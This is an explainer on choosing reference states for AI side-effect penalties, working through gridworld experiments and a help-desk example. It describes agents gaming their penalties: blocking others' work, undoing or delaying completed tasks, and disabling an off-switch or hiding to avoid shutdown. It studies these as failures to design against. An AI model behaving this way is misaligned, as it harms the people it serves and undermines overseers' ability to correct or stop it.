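# What to Measure an AI Agent's Side Effects Against When Its Simulated Environment Changes on Its Own

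## What is a side-effect penalty, and why does it need a reference state?

A side-effect penalty lowers an AI agent's reward when the agent changes things in its environment that its task did not call for. Designers add such penalties in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. To compute the penalty, the designer has to compare the current environment with a reference state, such as the environment at the beginning or as it would have been without the agent. Much of the research literature calls this reference state the baseline. The choice of reference state makes comparatively little difference while the agent is the only source of change, but once simulated coworkers, customers or scheduled jobs also change the environment, it determines whose changes the agent is penalized for.

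An agent acts in steps. At each step it observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. The state is everything in the environment that can change. In a simulated office, the state at a given moment is the contents of the mailboxes, the calendar and the ticket database. An episode is one complete run of the simulation, beginning from a state that the designer sets up. Over many episodes, the agent shifts towards behavior that has earned it more reward.

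A reward for completing a task doesn't account for the agent's other effects on its environment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase because the vase is in the shortest path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but not for every other thing in the room that the robot might damage. A general penalty for "change to the environment" would remove the need to list them all.

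Agents built on language models have the same weakness in office software. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven such models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks and recorded every write (an action that alters stored data). In 15.2% of runs, the agent made a write the user had not authorized. The figure was 12.8% among runs that reached the user's goal, though much of that came from deliberately ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. On tasks with clear instructions, 4.1% of successful runs still included an unauthorized write.

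### The penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the penalty in a form that covers most later proposals. At every step the agent receives

total reward = task reward − β · d(current state; reference state)

Here d is the deviation measure, which turns the difference between two states into a number, and β sets the penalty per unit of deviation.

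The deviation measure d does not distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones. A robot that makes an omelette has to break eggs, and the broken eggs count as deviation just as a broken vase does. The formula separates the two cases only by the relative sizes of the reward and the penalty. The reward for the omelette has to exceed the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the reward for saving a few seconds by walking through the vase has to be smaller than the penalty for breaking it. Designers therefore have to find a suitable range for β, the penalty's scale, by trial. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the one that gave the best results on a score that captured the designers' true preferences and was hidden from the agent. Designers have no such score outside toy problems. In their review of the field, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers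 to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) accordingly treat the choice of scale as a separate design decision, alongside the reference state and the deviation measure.

The reference state and the deviation measure can be chosen independently. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the wrong deviation measure makes an agent indifferent between a small accident and a large one, while the wrong reference state gives it an incentive to obstruct others or undo its own work.

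### The deviation measure

For an office whose state sits in a database, the simplest measure is a count of rows:

d(s; s′) = the number of database rows that differ between s and s′

Every row that exists in only one of the two versions, or that has different contents in each, adds one to the count. The count is easy to check by hand but crude, because deleting a customer's only contact record adds as much as fixing a comma. It also depends on what the designer includes in the state. Amodei and colleagues saw this weakness in any measure of distance, since a spinning fan can be either constant or constantly changing, depending on how it is represented. A database column that stores the time of the last automatic backup would cause the same problem.

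Two better-studied measures compare what the agent could still do from each state. The first is relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

This is the average, over every possible state x, of how much less reachable x is from the current state than from the reference state. |S| is the number of possible states. R(s; x), the reachability of x from s, lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 if s is x, shrinks by a constant factor for each step the agent would need to get to x, and is 0 if no sequence of actions leads there. With a factor of 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. With a factor of 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, only whether the agent can reach x.

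Earlier methods measured only how reachable the reference state was. Any irreversible act therefore received the maximum penalty, so after breaking one vase an agent could break a hundred more with no added penalty. Averaging reachability over all states fixes this, because each further broken vase puts more states out of reach. It also gives different penalties to acts that a row count would score the same. Deleting a note that nobody can restore cuts off every state in which the note exists, while an agent can change an edited address back in one step.

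Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, widened the idea from reaching states to earning rewards. Their measure is attainable utility, which in the notation of Krakovna and colleagues reads:

d(s; s′) = (1/|𝓡|) · Σᵣ |Vᵣ(s′) − Vᵣ(s)|

This is the average change, up or down, in how well the agent could do on a set 𝓡 of other goals. Each goal r is a reward function, |𝓡| is the number of goals, and Vᵣ(s) is the most an agent could earn under r starting from state s. Turner and colleagues drew these goals at random, and as few as five were enough in their experiments.

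Relative reachability penalizes only losses, whereas attainable utility also penalizes gains. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent that will be shut down if it does nothing could hide instead. Hiding would let it do far more than it could after a shutdown, and a measure that ignored gains would not penalize that.

Both measures have a practical limit. Exact relative reachability requires the reachability between all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues concede is infeasible to compute beyond gridworlds. Gridworlds are small boards of squares, and researchers ran most experiments in this field on them between 2018 and 2020. Even a modest database has far too many possible states for this calculation, so the running example below uses the row count.

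### Three reference states

Two of the three usual reference states depend on the agent doing nothing. A no-op is the action of doing nothing for one step. Krakovna and colleagues treat it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. A rollout is a simulation run forward from a given state under a fixed way of acting, such as taking a no-op at every step.

The starting-state reference is the environment as it was when the episode began. It needs no simulation at all, only a saved copy.

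The do-nothing run begins in that same starting state, and the agent takes a no-op at every step while everyone else continues to act. The state this run reaches at the same time step is the reference, which researchers call the inaction baseline.

The stepwise reference is the state that would have followed if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but skipped the latest one. Researchers call this the stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced.

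After three steps, the states line up as follows. Solid arrows are steps in which the agent acts, broken arrows are no-ops, and other actors may change the environment during any step.

```
step                0         1         2         3
what happened       s0 -----> s1 -----> s2 -----> s3
do-nothing run      s0 - - -> n1 - - -> n2 - - -> n3
last action skipped                     s2 - - -> m3
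```

For the current state, s3, the starting-state reference is s0, the do-nothing reference is n3, and the stepwise reference is m3. At step 4, the starting-state reference would still be s0, the do-nothing reference would be n4, and the stepwise reference would be the state reached by doing nothing for one step from s3. An immediate stepwise comparison would miss effects that take several steps to appear, such as a vase breaking after the agent sets it on a moving conveyor belt. Designers therefore often add rollouts from both s3 and m3 and compare the results.

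Turner and colleagues interpret each reference as an assumption about why the environment is worth preserving. Using the starting state assumes that someone has already put the environment in order. Using the do-nothing run assumes that ongoing processes will put it in order if it is left alone, and using the stepwise reference assumes that those processes keep adjusting to what the agent does.

In a simulated office, a no-op is easy to define as the agent making no tool call for one step. Defining it can be harder elsewhere. Amodei and colleagues noted that a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not being passive. On the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna said the lack of a clear "doing nothing" in the real world is one obstacle to using side-effect penalties there.

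Researchers also disagree about what the reference is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe course of action, which rules out using a no-op (doing nothing) as the reference for a car at speed on a highway. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, want it to represent whatever happens by default, good or bad, because they use it to filter out events that the agent did not cause. The second reading suits the question of which changes the agent caused. The two readings seldom conflict at a help desk that can get through a night without the agent.

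### When the references agree

If nothing in the office changes unless the agent changes it, the do-nothing run stays at s0, so it always matches the starting-state reference. Skipping the latest action leaves the office as it was one step earlier, so the stepwise reference matches the other two only until the agent first changes something. Under all three references, the agent caused every difference. If the penalty counts changed rows and the agent never changes a row twice, the stepwise penalties add up to the same total as a single penalty on the final state.

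These reference states differ once other actors change the environment. The starting state includes none of their changes, and the do-nothing run includes all the changes they would have made without the agent. The stepwise reference includes the changes they have made in the agent's presence, along with the agent's own earlier changes. A penalty measured from the starting state may reward interference, which means obstructing other actors only to lower the penalty. A penalty measured against a do-nothing run may reward offsetting, which means undoing the agent's own earlier effects to move back towards the reference.

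Most test environments for language-model agents have not raised the problem because they change only when the agent acts, as Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gaia2*. Their own simulated smartphone runs on a clock, so messages arrive on schedule and time passes even while the model is composing its next action. A do-nothing run for such an environment would have to match the agent's run by clock time, not by the number of actions. Other 2026 simulations also change on their own. In *VibeLifeBench* (2026), a flight can change to "delayed" without any notice to the agent, and in *Cowork-Gym* (2026), a simulated user edits the agent's workspace. The set of reference states has not changed, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) compares the same three and adopts the stepwise one.

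### The help-desk example

The example for all three references is an agent that works in a simulated help desk whose state is a database. Its task is to correct the address on order 17, which changes one row and gives a reward of 1. The deviation measure is the number of rows that differ from the reference state, and β is 0.01 per row, so a deviation of 100 rows would cancel the reward. The agent receives the penalty once, based on the state at the end of the episode, except under the stepwise reference, which requires a penalty after each action.

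Other actors are busy during the same episode. Without the agent, they change 44 rows, all of them different:

| Other actor | What it does | Rows changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nightly job | archives old tickets | 40 |
| Coworker | closes tickets | 3 |
| Customer | adds a reply | 1 |

They do the same thing in every run, whatever the agent does, except that the nightly job cannot run if someone has switched it off.

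Three agents attempt the task. All three correct the address, so all three earn the reward of 1.

| Agent | What it does | Rows it writes itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | corrects the address | 1 |
| Careless | corrects the address and deletes an unrelated note | 2 |
| Meddling | corrects the address and switches off the nightly job | 2 (one of them in the settings) |

Checking the agent's own writes doesn't remove the need for a reference state, because it shows whether each write was permitted but not what followed from it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* checks each write against a list of permitted ones. That check would catch both the careless and the meddling agent, but they would look equally bad, with one forbidden write each. The 40 tickets that the meddling agent left unarchived appear nowhere in the log of its writes, because it never touched them. They show up only when the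 final database is compared with one in which the job ran.

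## What goes wrong when changes are measured from the starting state?

The simplest check on the help-desk agents is to save a copy of the database before the run and compare the final database with it. On this measure the agent that switched off the nightly job does far better than the agent that did exactly what the task called for:

| Agent | Rows others changed | Rows the agent changed | Penalty | Reward after penalty |
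| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 44 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Careless | 44 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Meddling | 4 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The nightly job, the coworker and the customer changed 44 of the 45 rows counted against the careful agent, and an agent that did nothing all night would still have a penalty of 0.44. This alone does not change what an agent learns, because every agent that leaves the others alone has the same 44 rows added to its count. But it misleads anyone who reads the penalty as a measure of the agent's conduct. An evaluator who failed every run with more than ten changed rows would fail the careful agent and pass the meddling one. The careless agent's deleted note adds only 0.01 to its penalty of 0.46, so it is hard to tell apart from the careful agent.

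The meddling agent's high score is the more serious fault because an agent can learn to get it. Switching off the job changes one row in the settings and prevents changes to 40 tickets, so this interference lowers the penalty by 0.39. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Krakovna described a penalty without this fault as one that counts only the agent's own effects and ignores events in the environment, including other agents' effects.

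An agent that changes c rows to stop others from changing k rows gains β · (k − c). Interference is therefore rewarded whenever it prevents more changes than it makes, however small β is, and a larger β increases the gain. Suppose the designer raises β from 0.01 to 0.1 so that deleting the note matters. The penalty for deleting the note is now 0.1, but the agent gains 3.9 by switching off the job, nearly four times the reward for the task. The agent has a reason to interfere even without the task. At the original β, an agent that ignores order 17 and only switches off the job scores −0.05, while one that does nothing scores −0.44. Krakovna and colleagues later based their formal definition of interference on this kind of comparison, with the task reward set to zero.

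An agent can also lower the penalty by undoing the others' changes after they happen. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, points out that the agent has an incentive to force the environment back to its initial state. An agent with write access to the help desk could wait until the night's work was over, then take the 40 tickets out of the archive, reopen the three that the coworker closed and delete the customer's reply. If it restored every row exactly, only the corrected address would differ from the saved copy. Its reward after the penalty would be 0.99, higher than that of any agent in the table.

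### The sushi experiment

Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld called Sushi to test whether agents learn to interfere in practice. The scores below come from the 2019 revision of their work, which they first published in 2018.

The setup was the same for all their gridworlds. The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action and adjusts each entry towards the total reward that followed from that action. The share of its actions that were random fell steadily from 100% to zero over the first 9,000 of its 10,000 training episodes and stayed at zero for the rest. The agent also had to learn which states were reachable from which, and it treated any two different states as unreachable from each other until its own moves revealed a path between them.

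The team took the idea of a hidden performance score from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a suite of small test environments. They rescaled the score so that 1 stood for the behavior they wanted and 0 for the unwanted behavior the gridworld was designed to provoke, and averaged it over 20 random seeds (the numbers that fix a simulator's chance events). They also used this score to choose β, so every result is the best of eight settings.

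Sushi is a simulated environment set in a conveyor-belt restaurant. The belt carries a dish one square to the right after every action the agent takes, and a human at the end of the belt eats it. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode, and there is no penalty for moving. It can reach the goal by going left and then down, which leaves the dish alone, or by stepping into the dish's square, which knocks the dish off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps.

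Both routes earned the same reward, and an agent with no penalty took the harmless one most of the time, scoring 0.8. When Krakovna and colleagues added a penalty measured from the starting state, using either relative reachability or attainable utility, the agent took the sushi away from the human and the score fell to 0. With every penalty that used one of the other two reference states, the agent scored close to 1.

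The result follows from the formula for relative reachability, which averages the loss of reachability over all states. Every state in which the dish is whole was reachable at the start, and none is once the human has eaten the dish. The agent loses much less reachability if it knocks the dish off the belt. Attainable utility gives the same result because the agent can no longer achieve any goal that involves the dish once it has been eaten.

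The experiment shows that these penalties give the agent an incentive to interfere, but not how much task reward it would give up to do so. Because interfering did not reduce the agent's task reward, even the smallest β was enough to break the tie between the two routes, which is probably why none of the eight values tried prevented interference. In the help-desk example, an agent would give up as much as 0.39 of task reward, the amount by which switching off the job lowers the penalty.

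Turner and colleagues found the same behavior in a separate test. In their gridworld, a pallet moves towards a human, and the agent should reach its goal without blocking the pallet. They compared seven agents, including several versions of their attainable-utility agent that each differed in one design choice. Only the version that used the starting state as its reference stopped the pallet. The reference state made the difference, since the full version, which uses the stepwise reference, passed this test and the four others they ran.

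The evidence is less consistent when the outside event is the agent's own shutdown. Turner and colleagues designed a gridworld in which the agent is switched off before it reaches its goal unless it disables the off-switch. Their agent that was penalized for changes from the starting state disabled the switch unless they raised the scale of the penalty above 1. Krakovna and colleagues ran a version of the same test, and their agent did not disable the switch under any of the penalties measured from the starting state. They suggest this was because disabling the switch is irreversible.

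The problem remains even when the formula has no reference state. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues rewarded the agent directly for how well it could still carry out possible future tasks in the same environment. With no reference for what would happen by default, the agent again interfered, because a future task that needs the food is impossible once a human has eaten it. Most researchers had given up the starting state by then, and Lindner and colleagues noted in 2021 that recent work mainly used the two references based on doing nothing.

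### Why plain unreachability escapes

One penalty measured from the starting state did not lead the agent to take the sushi. It used unreachability, the older measure that relative reachability was meant to improve on:

d(s; s₀) = 1 − R(s; s₀)

In Sushi the agent can never return to the starting state s₀, whatever it does, so the reachability R is 0 and the penalty is 1 at every step on both routes. This has the same effect as a small fixed penalty for each move. It gives the agent a reason to finish quickly but no reason to prefer one route over another of equal length. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, the blog post accompanying the experiments, says this penalty avoids interference "arguably, for the wrong reason".

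The escape also seems to depend on details of the gridworld. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, a post about the first version of the experiment, reported that an agent penalized for losing the way back to the starting state did take the dish off the belt, even though the board had no reward at all. The lack of reward caused trouble with convergence, so the team later added the rewarded goal square. The two results therefore come from different boards, and neither post explains why the behavior changed.

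Two other gridworlds show why unreachability isn't a good substitute. In Box, a box blocks the way to the goal and nothing moves unless the agent moves it. The short path pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, and a slightly longer path pushes it to the side, from where the agent can move it again. Either push makes the exact starting position unreachable, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The unreachability penalty is therefore at its maximum on both paths, and the agent takes the short one. Vase has a conveyor belt like the one in Sushi, but the object on it is a vase that will break at the end, and the agent's task is to take it off. With the starting state as the reference, the scores were:

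| Deviation measure | Sushi | Vase | Box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Unreachability | no interference | good | 0 |
| Relative reachability | 0 | good | near 1 |
| Attainable utility | 0 | good | near 1 |

In both Sushi and Vase, a penalty measured from the starting state favors preserving the object on the belt. That is right in Vase, where the task is to save the vase, but wrong in Sushi, where someone is waiting to eat the sushi. Nothing in the starting state distinguishes the two cases.

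### What the starting state gets right

The starting state is by far the easiest reference to obtain, since it requires only a saved copy. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) found that copying all 18 tables of a simulated customer-service system, with 10,633 rows, took 0.304 seconds. Krakovna and colleagues had to give their agent a perfect model of the environment for the other two references, so that it could compute what would happen after a no-op.

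Measuring from the starting state is also correct as long as nobody else acts, as in Box, where relative reachability and attainable utility both scored close to 1 with this baseline. This is why it has worked in research on safe exploration, where a robot learns by trial and error and also learns to return to its starting position between trials. It is also why Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, can judge office agents by comparing copies of the database from before and after each run. Each run has its own isolated copy of the software, so they can attribute any difference to the agent's actions alone.

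Another argument, from Rohin Shah and colleagues, is that the starting state contains information about what people want. An agent that enters a room full of intact vases can infer that people have taken care not to break them. Lindner and colleagues cite this argument as a reason why penalizing large changes is a reasonable rough guide. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) shows mathematically that if the agent can always return to the starting state, there is a limit on how much it can have reduced the value that people could obtain from the environment, because whatever was possible at the start is still possible after the return. The same paper acknowledges that irreversible events often make it impossible to keep the starting state reachable.

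The argument about what people want is weaker when they have set up processes as well as objects. The settings row that keeps the nightly job running is also part of the help desk's starting state, and somebody chose it, but a row count gives it no more weight than any other row. To keep the agent from gaining by switching off the job, the designer would have to count the settings row as more than 40 ordinary rows, which would require already knowing how much work the job does. Krakovna and colleagues therefore expect that Shah's method, which infers people's preferences from the starting state, would lead to interference wherever the environment changes on its own.

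The starting state is becoming a worse baseline for language-model agents as more of their test environments change on their own. In *EnvOS* (2026), an audit of agents that operate computers, a clinic moves a session to another location while the agent is making a booking, and an insurer changes a policy limit before the agent has calculated the amount to approve. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of long desktop tasks, the services the agent uses can change the task while it works. A comparison with the starting state would count all of these changes against the agent. No one appears to have trained a language-model agent with a penalty based on this comparison and checked whether it learned to block such changes, so the direct evidence for interference still comes from gridworlds.

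### Exempting the changes that others make

Designers who want to keep the starting state as the baseline can add a list of tables or fields whose changes don't count. Such lists usually start with the clock, whose moving hands Turner and colleagues gave as an example of a normal change that is penalized when measured from the starting state. Agent-Diff ignores fields such as the time of a row's last update and fails the agent for any other change that the task doesn't call for. Khurdi removes a list of "volatile" columns before comparing the two copies, then checks the remaining differences against a list of changes that the task permits.

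Both lists can be short because little else happens in these environments. When Khurdi replayed identical actions in five fresh copies of the system, only timestamps differed. But a second check that covered every tool in the finished tasks found another column that had to go on the list.

A busy office needs much wider exemptions. Suppose the help desk's designer exempts the table of customer replies and the ticket table, which the nightly job and the coworker change. The careful agent now has a penalty of 0.01 and the meddling agent 0.02, so interfering no longer lowers the penalty. But if another agent corrects the address and also deletes 200 open tickets, its penalty is also 0.01, because the exemption covers its own damage along with everyone else's changes. The exemption also covers the 40 tickets that the meddling agent left unarchived, so the meddling agent scores the same as the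 careless agent, provided the deleted note was in a table that still counts.

The designer could exempt single fields instead of whole tables. If changes to a ticket's "archived" and "closed" fields are exempt, deleting a ticket still counts as a side effect, but the agent can archive a live complaint or close an unanswered ticket without penalty. Khurdi describes this trade-off for his lists of permitted changes, where a list that is too narrow leads to false reports of damage and one that is too wide lets real damage go unreported. He also warns that if a rule identifies rows by a field that the task itself changes, such as a status, the rule stops matching once the agent has done its job and reports damage that never happened.

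Someone also has to update the list of exemptions whenever the other actors in the environment change. If the company adds a weekly billing job that writes 60 rows to the invoice table, then until the designer exempts that table, an agent can gain by switching off the job. For some actors, nobody can write the list in advance. The simulated user in *Cowork-Gym* reviews the agent's intermediate results and edits the shared workspace in response, so the files the user changes depend on how the work goes. Exempting every file the user might change would leave almost nothing to compare.

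A more exact rule would exempt only the changes that the designer expects, such as tickets closed more than 30 days ago moving to the archive tonight. The agent could no longer archive a live complaint without penalty, and if the rule also required the old tickets to move, an agent that stopped them would show up in the comparison. But to write this rule, the designer has to predict by hand what the office would look like in the morning without the agent. A simulator can work that out by running the night once with the agent idle.

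## What goes wrong when the reference is a run in which the agent does nothing?

To use a do-nothing run for the help desk, the designer starts a second copy of the simulation from the same saved database and leaves the agent idle. The other actors change the same 44 rows as in the careful agent's run. Those changes cancel when the designer compares the two copies, so the corrected address is the only difference.

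| Agent | Rows that differ from the do-nothing run | Penalty | Reward after penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Careless | 2 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Meddling | 42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The meddling agent did best against the starting state but does worst against the run in which the agent does nothing. It differs from that run in 42 rows, which are the address, the setting it switched off and the 40 tickets that the job would have archived. An agent that changes c rows to stop others from changing k rows gains β · (k − c) against the starting state but loses β · (c + k) against the do-nothing run. The score of the agent that puts back all the night's work before morning falls from 0.99 to 0.55.

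These figures, like the rest of this section, assume that chance events come out the same in both runs and that the other actors behave the same whatever the agent does.

### Why interference stops paying

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues gave interference a formal definition. It starts from a default policy. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the default policy describes what the agent does when it has no task, such as taking a no-op at every step. The agent should depart from the default only to complete its task. To check whether a penalty gives it some other reason to do so, they set the task reward to zero and add up what is left:

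W(π) = E[ r₀ + γ · r₁ + γ² · r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy the agent follows from the starting state, and rₜ is the penalty (a negative number) or bonus it receives at step t. E is the average over chance events, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later penalties and bonuses count for less. An interference incentive exists if any policy has a higher W than the default policy.

By this test, the starting-state reference gives the help-desk agent an interference incentive, because an agent that only switched off the nightly job scored −0.05, higher than the −0.44 for an agent that did nothing. When the reference is the do-nothing run, the idle agent scores 0 and the agent that switches off the job scores −0.41.

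An agent that does nothing is always in the same state as the reference, so its deviation is zero. Deviations are never negative, so no other policy can have a smaller one. This holds for the row count and for the deviation measures based on reachability and attainable utility.

Krakovna and colleagues needed a longer argument because they used a bonus for possible future tasks instead of a penalty. Each future task is to reach some goal state, and its bonus is the reachability of that state, which is γⁿ if the goal is n steps away.

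They use a two-state world to show that this bonus alone gives the agent a reason to interfere. By default the world moves from state A to state B and cannot return, but the agent can hold it in A. Holding it there keeps both states reachable, so the agent gains by doing so unless the future task is far more likely to need B than A. With γ at 0.99, B would have to be at least 100 times as likely.

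Their remedy also measures the distance to the goal from the state that the do-nothing run has reached. If the goal is n steps from the agent's current state and n′ steps from the do-nothing run's state, the bonus becomes γ raised to the larger of n and n′. Since γ is below 1, the bonus can never exceed γ to the power n′, which is what an agent following the default policy receives. The same holds for every future task and at every step, so no policy can collect a larger total bonus than the default. This is their Proposition 2, which holds for deterministic environments, where the same actions always have the same results.

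In the sushi restaurant, once the human has eaten the dish in the do-nothing run, no goal that needs the dish can be reached in that run. The bonus for those goals is therefore 0 whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by taking the dish.

The guarantee covers only interference that the penalty or bonus itself encourages. If switching off the nightly job made the database faster and helped the agent finish its task, the agent might still switch it off, and comparison with the do-nothing run would only ensure that it was penalized for the 41 rows.

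### The future-task experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the bonus with and without the default policy in a new version of Sushi. Reaching the goal paid 1, and the route that took the dish off the belt was longer than the one that left it alone. They chose the largest β at which the agent still earned its full task reward, or 90% of it for agents that estimated the bonus with a neural network. They then counted how often the agent interfered over its last 1,000 training episodes:

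| Bonus | Interferences per episode, without a default policy | Interferences per episode, with a default policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computed exactly | 1 | 0 |
| Estimated by a neural network | 0.64 | 0.05 |

The exact agents behaved as the theory predicts. The neural version matters because the exact calculation ran out of memory on the largest board tested, a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. The network was small and its estimates were imperfect, so Proposition 2 does not strictly apply to it, and some interference remained. The neural agent also caused some side effects on boards where nothing moves by itself. In Box, it pushed the box into the corner in 22% of episodes, while an agent without a bonus did so in every episode. The choice of default policy did not change the 22% rate.

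The agents worked out the reference without a perfect simulator. They estimated the effect of doing nothing from their own experience, and assumed that nothing would change in states where they had never tried it. Krakovna and colleagues got similar results with an exact model. Estimating the effect this way probably works less well in a busy office, where an agent that has rarely been idle has little experience of what happens when it is.

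### Offsetting

The agent's task is not done in the do-nothing run, so completing it counts as a deviation. An agent that has already collected its reward can then lower its penalty by undoing the work.

Krakovna and colleagues used the Vase environment to show that this baseline can give an agent an incentive to undo its own work. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The vase breaks in the do-nothing run, so once the agent has saved it, the intact vase is penalized as a deviation at every remaining step. If the agent then puts the vase back on the belt, the vase breaks as it would have done anyway, the penalties stop, and the agent keeps the reward.

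Whether an agent did this depended on the deviation measure. The measures compared differ in whether they treat a state as less reachable when it is more steps away, and in whether they count gains as well as losses.

| Deviation measure | Does distance matter? | What counts | Did the agent put the vase back? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unreachability | yes | losses | yes |
| Unreachability | no | losses | no |
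| Relative reachability | yes | losses | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | gains and losses | yes |
| Relative reachability | no | losses | no |
| Relative reachability | no | gains and losses | yes |
| Attainable utility | yes | losses | some of the time |
| Attainable utility | yes | gains and losses | yes |

The two versions that reliably avoided offsetting did so because they don't penalize saving the vase, which leaves the agent nothing to offset. An agent holding an intact vase can still break it, so it can still reach every state that is reachable in the do-nothing run. A version that counts distance gives a small penalty for saving the vase, because the broken vase is then a few steps further away. A version that counts gains also penalizes this, because having an intact vase is itself a deviation from the do-nothing run. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the mixed result for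 attainable utility to training that had probably not converged.

Both versions also have other problems. A measure that ignores distance and gains does not penalize changes the agent could reverse, even if it never reverses them. At the help desk, an agent could overwrite a hundred correct addresses without penalty as long as it could still type them in again.

Each version also failed another of the team's tests. Unreachability let the agent push the box into the corner. With a do-nothing run as the reference, relative reachability that counts only lost options led the agent to disable the off-switch, because staying on only adds options. No measure the team paired with the do-nothing run behaved well in all four gridworlds.

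Offsetting is easy to reproduce at the help desk. Suppose the designer gives the reward of 1 as soon as the address becomes correct. The careful agent scores 0.99 if it stops there. If it then changes the address back, the database matches the do-nothing run and the agent scores 1, but the customer's parcel goes to the old address. The gain is 0.01 per address, so an agent that has corrected 50 addresses gains 0.50 by reverting them all.

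The incentive is stronger if the agent receives the penalty at every step, as in Vase. In an episode of 50 steps, correcting an address at step 3 would add a total penalty of 0.48, while correcting it at the last step would add only 0.01. The agent would therefore gain by delaying its work as well as by undoing it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* gives this repeated penalty as a reason to use the stepwise reference instead.

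Designers sometimes want an agent to offset its effects. If the careless agent restores the note it deleted, its penalty also falls by 0.01, but this time the help desk is better off. Krakovna and colleagues argue in their 2020 paper that whether offsetting is desirable depends on whether the effect is part of the task's purpose. The new address is the purpose of the task, whereas the note was deleted by accident. A comparison with the do-nothing run treats the two changes alike because it records each only as a row that differs.

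*Low impact agency* argues that some short-term offsetting is desirable, such as a robot closing a door it had to open, but that reversing changes made long ago can do severe harm because people may have made decisions based on those changes.

### Paying for the task to stay done

One answer is to keep the same reference and change the task reward. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna, writing on the forum LessWrong as Vika (2020), proposes rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete instead of at the moment of completion. In Vase, the agent would earn 1 in every state where the vase is intact and 0 otherwise. She reasons that a designer cannot list everything the agent should not do, but is responsible for specifying what it should achieve anyway.

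At the help desk, this means checking the address at the end of the episode. The agent would then lose the reward of 1 if it reverted the address to reduce its penalty by 0.01, so it would have no incentive to offset that change. The agent could still lower its penalty by restoring the deleted note.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this approach:

- A state in which the task is done can also contain damage. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also be large enough to make it pursue that state and ignore the damage.
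- Some tasks have no finished state. The agent earns reward at many points along the way, and no single state shows that it has done the job.
- An agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being shut down.

How serious these objections are depends on how the designer gives the reward. The objection about shutdown applies if the agent receives a reward at every step while the address is correct, but not if the designer gives a single reward based on the final database, whether or not someone has switched the agent off by then.

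The first objection is harder to answer. At the original β, the agent would damage up to 99 rows if that were the only way to correct the address. Any task reward can make some damage worthwhile to the agent, but a reward that builds up step by step makes the problem worse, because the total can become much larger than the designer intended. The objection about unfinished tasks also stands. An agent that is supposed to answer every customer within ten minutes is rewarded for speed, and the database in the morning may not show how long anyone waited.

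For cases where the task reward cannot stop the agent from undoing its own work, the same post suggests restarting the do-nothing run from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. After the agent corrects the address, the new run starts from a database that already contains the correction, so reverting it would count as a deviation. This works only if rewards are rare and each one marks real progress. An agent that received a small reward for every step in the right direction would keep resetting its reference.

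Restarting also makes any earlier damage part of the new reference. If the careless agent deletes the note before it corrects the address, the restarted run begins without the note. The designer therefore has to penalize the agent for the damage at the restart, after which the agent has no reason to restore the note. According to the post, the designer should also simulate the future at each restart to catch effects that have not yet appeared.

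Lindner and colleagues suggest separating the two kinds of offsetting by cause. The designer would use a causal graph, a diagram of which facts depend on which others, and count the facts that depend on the goal as consequences of the task. For order 17, these would include the shipping label and the delivery. The agent would have to leave those alone but could undo anything else. The researchers propose this as a direction for research and consider extending it to tasks without a clear goal an open problem. Someone would also have to draw the graph, which for a busy office could take as much work as predicting by hand what everyone will do overnight.

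### What counts as doing nothing

An agent can do nothing in more than one sense, though the discussion so far has assumed a single obvious one. The earliest proposal of this kind used a different meaning from most later work. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) measures impact against a world in which the AI is never successfully turned on. To make this a definite event, the paper supposes that the start signal passes through a wire in an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The penalty depends on how much the likely state of the world if the signal gets through differs from its likely state if the gas blocks it.

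A world without the agent is not quite the same as one in which the agent is present but idle. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the signal to turn the AI on failed, people would probably suspect a fault and try again. They propose keeping the AI in a sealed box so nobody can see whether it is running. Any difference between the two worlds would then come from the AI's decisions rather than from people's knowledge that it exists.

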